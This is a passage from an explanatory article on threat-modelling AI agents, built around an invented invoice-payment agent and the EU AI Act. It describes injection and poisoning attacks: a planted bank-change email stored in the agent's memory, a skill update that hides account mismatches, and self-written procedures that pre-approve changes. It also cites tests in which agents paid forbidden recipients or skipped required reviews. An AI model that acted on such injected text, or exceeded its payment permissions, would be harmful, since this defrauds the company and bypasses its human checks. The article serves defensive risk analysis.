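The guidance also warns that existing threat lists may miss attacks unique to agents. It recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, which is used to find harm arising from interactions between components, and a related method for investigating incidents. Both methods suit agents well because each component can work as designed while the combination leaks data. However, the guidance doesn't list the changes that should reopen a threat model. It also creates no legal duty by itself, and its disclaimer describes the material as general in nature.

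### Binding duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on monitoring and substantial modification are legally binding, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules would probably cover an agent that scores job applications but not an ordinary travel-booking agent.

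A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. The table combines dates from National Law Review, a legal guide to *Article 72* and Modulos, which sells AI governance software:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The amendment took effect |
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
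| August 2, 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already cover |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

Other high-risk systems on the market before the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos. A large update to an old agent could therefore bring it under the Act.

The monitoring duty falls on the provider, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that builds a recruiting agent for its own use can therefore be a provider. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies. Article 72 doesn't mention threat modeling,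 but the tests and signs of failure in a threat record would supply some of this data.

A substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, applies this rule even if the current user continues to use the modified system.

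As an exception, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the documents for the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the changes must have been assessed at that point. A recruiting agent that learns each recruiter's preferred report layout could easily meet this test. One that writes its own rules for ranking candidates would have more trouble, because those rules did not exist at the time of the assessment. The provider might argue that it had assessed the process for writing them, but the exception refers to the changes themselves. Providers of high-risk agents therefore have a legal reason, as well as a security one, to limit what their agents may change.

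The Act's definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions, so it can cover an authorized agent that causes harm without an attacker. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that US definitions don't fit such cases. Under the Act, though, the incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an employee notices a false memory just before the agent acts on it, the Act's definition probably doesn't apply, but the team should still reopen the threat because an assumption has failed.

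## A worked threat model for one agent

Suppose a manufacturer that makes 150 supplier payments a month installs an agent to handle its invoices. The company, its agent and every figure about them are invented for illustration.

The agent reads suppliers' emails in a shared mailbox and keeps notes on each vendor in persistent memory. A free third-party skill extracts the amount and account number from each invoice and warns the agent if the account differs from the one in its notes. The agent then prepares a payment to the account in its notes, and the payment tool sends the money the same day. If the notes don't explain a mismatch, the agent passes the case to an accounts clerk instead. Each night, a background job reviews past cases and writes new procedures, favoring whatever led to prompt payments without complaints.

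### Assets, boundaries and sources of harm

The most obvious asset is the company's money, and the payment credential is another. The agent's notes and procedures are also assets because the agent acts on them without asking anyone. So are the confidential prices and contracts in the mailbox. The company also depends on its suppliers' goodwill, which it could lose by paying late.

Text and commands cross five trust boundaries:

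| Boundary | What crosses it | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside world to agent | Emails and invoices | Anyone who knows the address |
| Email to vendor notes | Facts that the agent decides to save | Anyone whose email the agent reads |
| Skill to agent | Instructions, extracted figures and warnings | The skill's author and the invoice's author |
| Agent to payment tool | An account number and an amount | Anyone who has influenced the agent |
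| Case logs to procedures | Rules for future cases | Anyone whose text is in the logs |

The most likely attacker is a thief posing as a supplier. A thief who has taken over a supplier's real mailbox is more dangerous, because the sender's address is genuine. The skill's author could turn hostile or lose control of the skill, and a dishonest employee could edit the notes. The agent itself may misread an invoice, or skip a check because the nightly job favors speed. Harm can also come from ordinary events, such as a change in company policy that nobody tells the agent about.

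### A false change of bank details

In a common fraud, a thief poses as a supplier, emails a company a new account number and waits for the next payment. This is a form of business email compromise, which cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a version in which text hidden in an invoice makes an AI financial assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's.

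The fraud against the invoice agent exploits a weakness from each of the four stages. During design, the team let the agent save anything useful from an email without recording the source. They wanted it to remember things like a supplier's holiday closure, but the same rule also lets it save an account number.

At deployment, the company gave the agent a payment credential that can send any amount to any account. Someone would have had to maintain any limits on amounts or recipients.

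At runtime, the agent receives an email, supposedly from a steel supplier, announcing a change of bank. No invoice is due, so the agent saves the new account number and the stated reason in its notes. When the supplier's real invoice arrives with the old number, the skill reports a mismatch, but the agent accepts the explanation in its notes and pays the thief. In a *ClawSafety* (2026) test, an agent recognized a last-minute change in an email as likely fraud because it conflicted with the agent's other records. The agent missed the fraud when a file planted earlier made the change look planned.

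In post-deployment learning, the nightly job finds several payments to the new account and no complaints, because the supplier hasn't yet noticed that its money is missing. It also finds an older case in which the clerk phoned the same supplier and approved a genuine change. From these cases it writes the procedure "changes from this vendor are pre-approved", which omits the phone call that justified the earlier approval. The thief can now switch to another account without first planting an explanation.

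Procedures can go wrong in this way even when every case they are based on is true. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) chose up to 15 successful past cases in which a certain behavior was correct, and added notes crediting the success to that behavior. Two systems that learn skills from experience then applied that behavior where it was wrong. The attack success rate ranged from 18% to 96%, and both extremes came from the same language task, but with different learning systems. The researchers could select and annotate the cases, which a thief who only sends emails can't do, and none of their tests involved payments.

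The theft can happen without the new procedure, which mainly makes the theft easier to repeat. The entry stage for the whole chain is design and the harm stage is runtime, but the team should still record all four weaknesses.

### Estimating the chance and the loss

Suppose the company receives four hostile emails a month and each has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the formula for repeated exposure gives the chance of at least one success:

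- in a month, 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%
- in a year, 1 − 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 91.5%

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written against a payment agent in a public contest. Across 14 models with no outside check, 140 runs paid a recipient the rules didn't permit, and 67 of those runs used attacks from a single contest session. If the four emails each month are near copies that succeed or fail together, the company faces 12 independent attempts a year instead of 48, and the chance of at least one success falls to about 46%.

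The number of payments the false note can affect depends on how often the agent retrieves it. Suppose the agent retrieves it for 20% of payments, because the search also returns it for suppliers with similar names or goods. That is 30 of the 150 payments if the note lasts a month, or 7 of 35 if notes expire after a week.

Most of these payments go to other suppliers, so the false number doesn't affect them. If the steel supplier sends one $20,000 invoice a week, the thief receives about $80,000 in a month. Having the note expire after a week would cut the loss to one $20,000 payment.

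A limit on the payment credential would also reduce the loss without removing it. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an agent with four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an alternative recipient for each payment but will change at most one of them. Suppose the payer changes the recipient of the 12-unit payment, but the payment service hasn't yet received the update. If the service allows changed payments totaling up to 12 units, a compromised agent could send 12 units to the old recipient and the three smaller payments to their alternatives, so all 24 units would go to the wrong recipients. Allowing only one changed payment reduces the worst-case loss to 16 units. A trusted check of the current plan before the payments fall due reduces it to zero. For the invoice company, this suggests that checking the account before paying matters more than finding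 the best limit.

### A skill that hides the warning

The third-party skill is also a weak point, because the agent relies on it to notice a wrong account number. If a later version told the agent to ignore mismatches for vendors with an "exception" on file, a thief could get past the check with just a false exception.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng et al., 2026) includes a very similar case, in which altered skill instructions and a false vendor exception suppress findings about mismatched bank accounts. Across its 155 cases, attacks succeeded 15.5% to 50.3% of the time, depending on the model and the program around it. These rates average over many kinds of task and come mostly from older models, so they don't give a rate for the invoice agent.

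They also tested two defenses on 60 cases. Written safety policies reduced successful attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Runtime guardrails blocked some risky tool calls but didn't lower the overall attack success rate. A stronger defense for the invoice agent is to have the payment tool compare the account numbers itself, so that payment doesn't depend on the skill's report.

### An accident without an attacker

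Suppose the agent's instructions let it pay invoices under $50,000 without a review by the procurement department. The company then lowers the limit to $25,000, but nobody updates the instructions. If six payments a month fall between the two limits, the agent skips six required reviews a month. This failure happens on every such payment, so it may affect more payments than the fraud does.

An example in *TRACE* (2026) follows the same pattern. An agent handled a $45,000 invoice under an outdated rule, although current policy required a review for invoices above $25,000. The vendor's record also had a flag requiring review. The agent retrieved the record but ignored the flag because its instructions didn't tell it to check that field.

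*Case Studies*, which draws on OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), lists outdated policy among the threats to an agent that reimburses expenses. It adds that the agent might approve a claim once and flag an identical one later. One successful test of the invoice agent's approval rule would therefore be weak evidence that the agent always applies it. It is safer to have the payment tool look up the current limit and enforce it.

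### Comparing three defenses

**Blocking memory writes from email** is a design-stage control that prevents the false note from being created, so the note can't affect any payments. But an email can still mislead the agent during the session in which it arrives. In one test task in *Render Before Reading* (2026), an attack disguised as an ordinary invoice worked on all four models it targeted. The nightly job needs the same block, because the logs it reads contain the emails. The drawback is that the agent remembers useful news from suppliers only if the clerk enters it.

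**Confirming new bank details by a separate channel** is a runtime control. The clerk calls the supplier on the number in the signed contract before adding the account to a list of approved payees. The payment tool rejects any account that isn't on the list, and the agent can't edit the list.

Uchibeke's results support enforcing such a list outside the model. With a check on the recipient and amount, none of 69,297 runs paid a forbidden recipient, compared with 140 of 76,842 without it. Permitted payments still went through in 25,370 runs. The check ignored the conversation, so it also stopped attacks that contained a forged message saying the recipient had passed verification. Uchibeke's company makes the check. The result assumes the list is correct, and Uchibeke acknowledges that a payment to a permitted recipient can still be fraudulent.

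The telephone calls would take the clerk about 70 minutes a month, assuming three genuine changes and four false ones at ten minutes each. Suppose the clerk wrongly accepts one false change in 20, independently of whether the email fooled the agent. Each hostile email then has a 0.25% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in a year falls from 91.5% to about 11%.

The clerk must place the call, because a familiar voice on an incoming call proves little. SecureWorld's *FBI*, an article on the bureau's fraud figures, reports that criminals now use voice cloning in business email compromise.

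The payment tool should also treat a missing confirmation as a refusal. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested six models on 27 office tasks in which company records determined whether an action was allowed. The models took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs when the deciding record was missing, and in 3.5% when the record showed that they lacked permission. Four privacy tasks accounted for most of the difference, and the difference in the other tasks could be due to chance. The rule is still worth having because it adds almost no burden.

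**Reviewing new procedures** applies during post-deployment learning. It prevents a mistake in one case from becoming a rule, but it comes too late to stop the first theft. The clerk also needs to see what a procedure would do. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), all 15 models acting as approvers accepted an email when they saw only the agent's description of it, but refused when they saw the actual email, which also went to a second address. The clerk could see which of last month's payments the new procedure would have handled differently, and which conditions from the original cases it leaves out.

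| Defense | Stage at which it acts | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block memory writes from email | Design | One email affecting many later payments | Attacks within a session, and email text in the nightly logs |
| Confirm new bank details by a separate channel | Runtime | Payments to an unconfirmed account | Clerk errors, false invoices from approved suppliers, and the false note itself |
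| Review new procedures | Post-deployment learning | A bad decision becoming a general rule | The first theft, and rules whose danger the clerk misses |

If the company can adopt only one defense, it should choose the separate channel, because that protects the money whether the false number came from an email, a note, the skill or a procedure. Blocking memory writes is easy to add. The company needs review only as long as it uses the nightly job, and it could switch the job off if it has no time for review.

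None of the three would prevent the accident with the outdated limit. The nightly job might even turn the skipped reviews into a procedure, since those payments went out quickly and nobody complained.

### The completed threat table

All six threats cause harm at runtime, so the table lists only the stage at which each one enters. The fraud takes up four rows because each weakness it exploits has its own control.

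| Threat | Entry stage | Control | What the control assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email text becomes a vendor note | Design | Block memory writes from email | Email text has no other route into the notes |
| The credential can pay anyone any amount | Deployment | A payee list and a limit per payment | The payment tool enforces both |
| An email gives false bank details | Runtime | Confirmation by telephone | The tool rejects unconfirmed accounts |
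| A procedure pre-approves changes | Post-deployment learning | Review by the clerk | No procedure takes effect before review |
| The skill hides a mismatch | Deployment | The payment tool compares accounts | The tool doesn't rely on the skill's report |
| The agent follows an outdated approval limit | Design | The payment tool looks up the limit | Staff keep the limit current, and the tool reads it |

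Now suppose the company replaces its payment tool with one based on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which requires a signed mandate for each payment. A new tool is one of the events that reopen a threat model, and the column of assumptions shows which rows it affects:

| Threat | Reopen? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email text becomes a vendor note | No | The new tool doesn't write to the notes |
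| The credential can pay anyone any amount | Yes | The new credential may have different limits |
| An email gives false bank details | Yes | The new tool may accept accounts that aren't on the list |
| A procedure pre-approves changes | No | The clerk still reviews every procedure |
| The skill hides a mismatch | Yes | The new tool may not compare accounts |
| The agent follows an outdated approval limit | Yes | The new tool may not look up the limit |

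The signature doesn't remove the need for these checks. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security test of the same protocol, explains that signed mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produced it. A deceived agent could submit a valid mandate with the thief's account number.

The threat in the vendor notes row stays resolved only if the new tool returns nothing more than a status code. If it also returned messages written by payees, outsiders would have another way to get text into the notes. Four of the six rows depend on this tool, so a fault in it could disable several controls at once. The company should test each control before it sends real money through the tool.

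### What the numbers cannot settle

The 5% success rate is the least well supported figure in this threat model. In Zhao and Lin's main test, 12 models took forbidden actions in 0.9% to 37.3% of the runs where they should have refused. The tasks covered much more than payment fraud, and Zhao and Lin warn that these rates are not estimates of risk in real use. A company could test its own agent, but a small test would leave the rate very uncertain. One success in 20 independent test emails suggests a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13% to 25%. With 48 emails a year, the yearly chance of at least one success would then be anywhere from about 6% to near certainty.

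More tests would narrow the range for the emails the company thought to try. They wouldn't show how many hostile emails will arrive next year or how good the attackers will be. The estimates also can't determine how much risk is acceptable, since a loss of $80,000 might be a nuisance to one manufacturer and ruin another. They cover only the threats in the table and don't show how many the team has missed.
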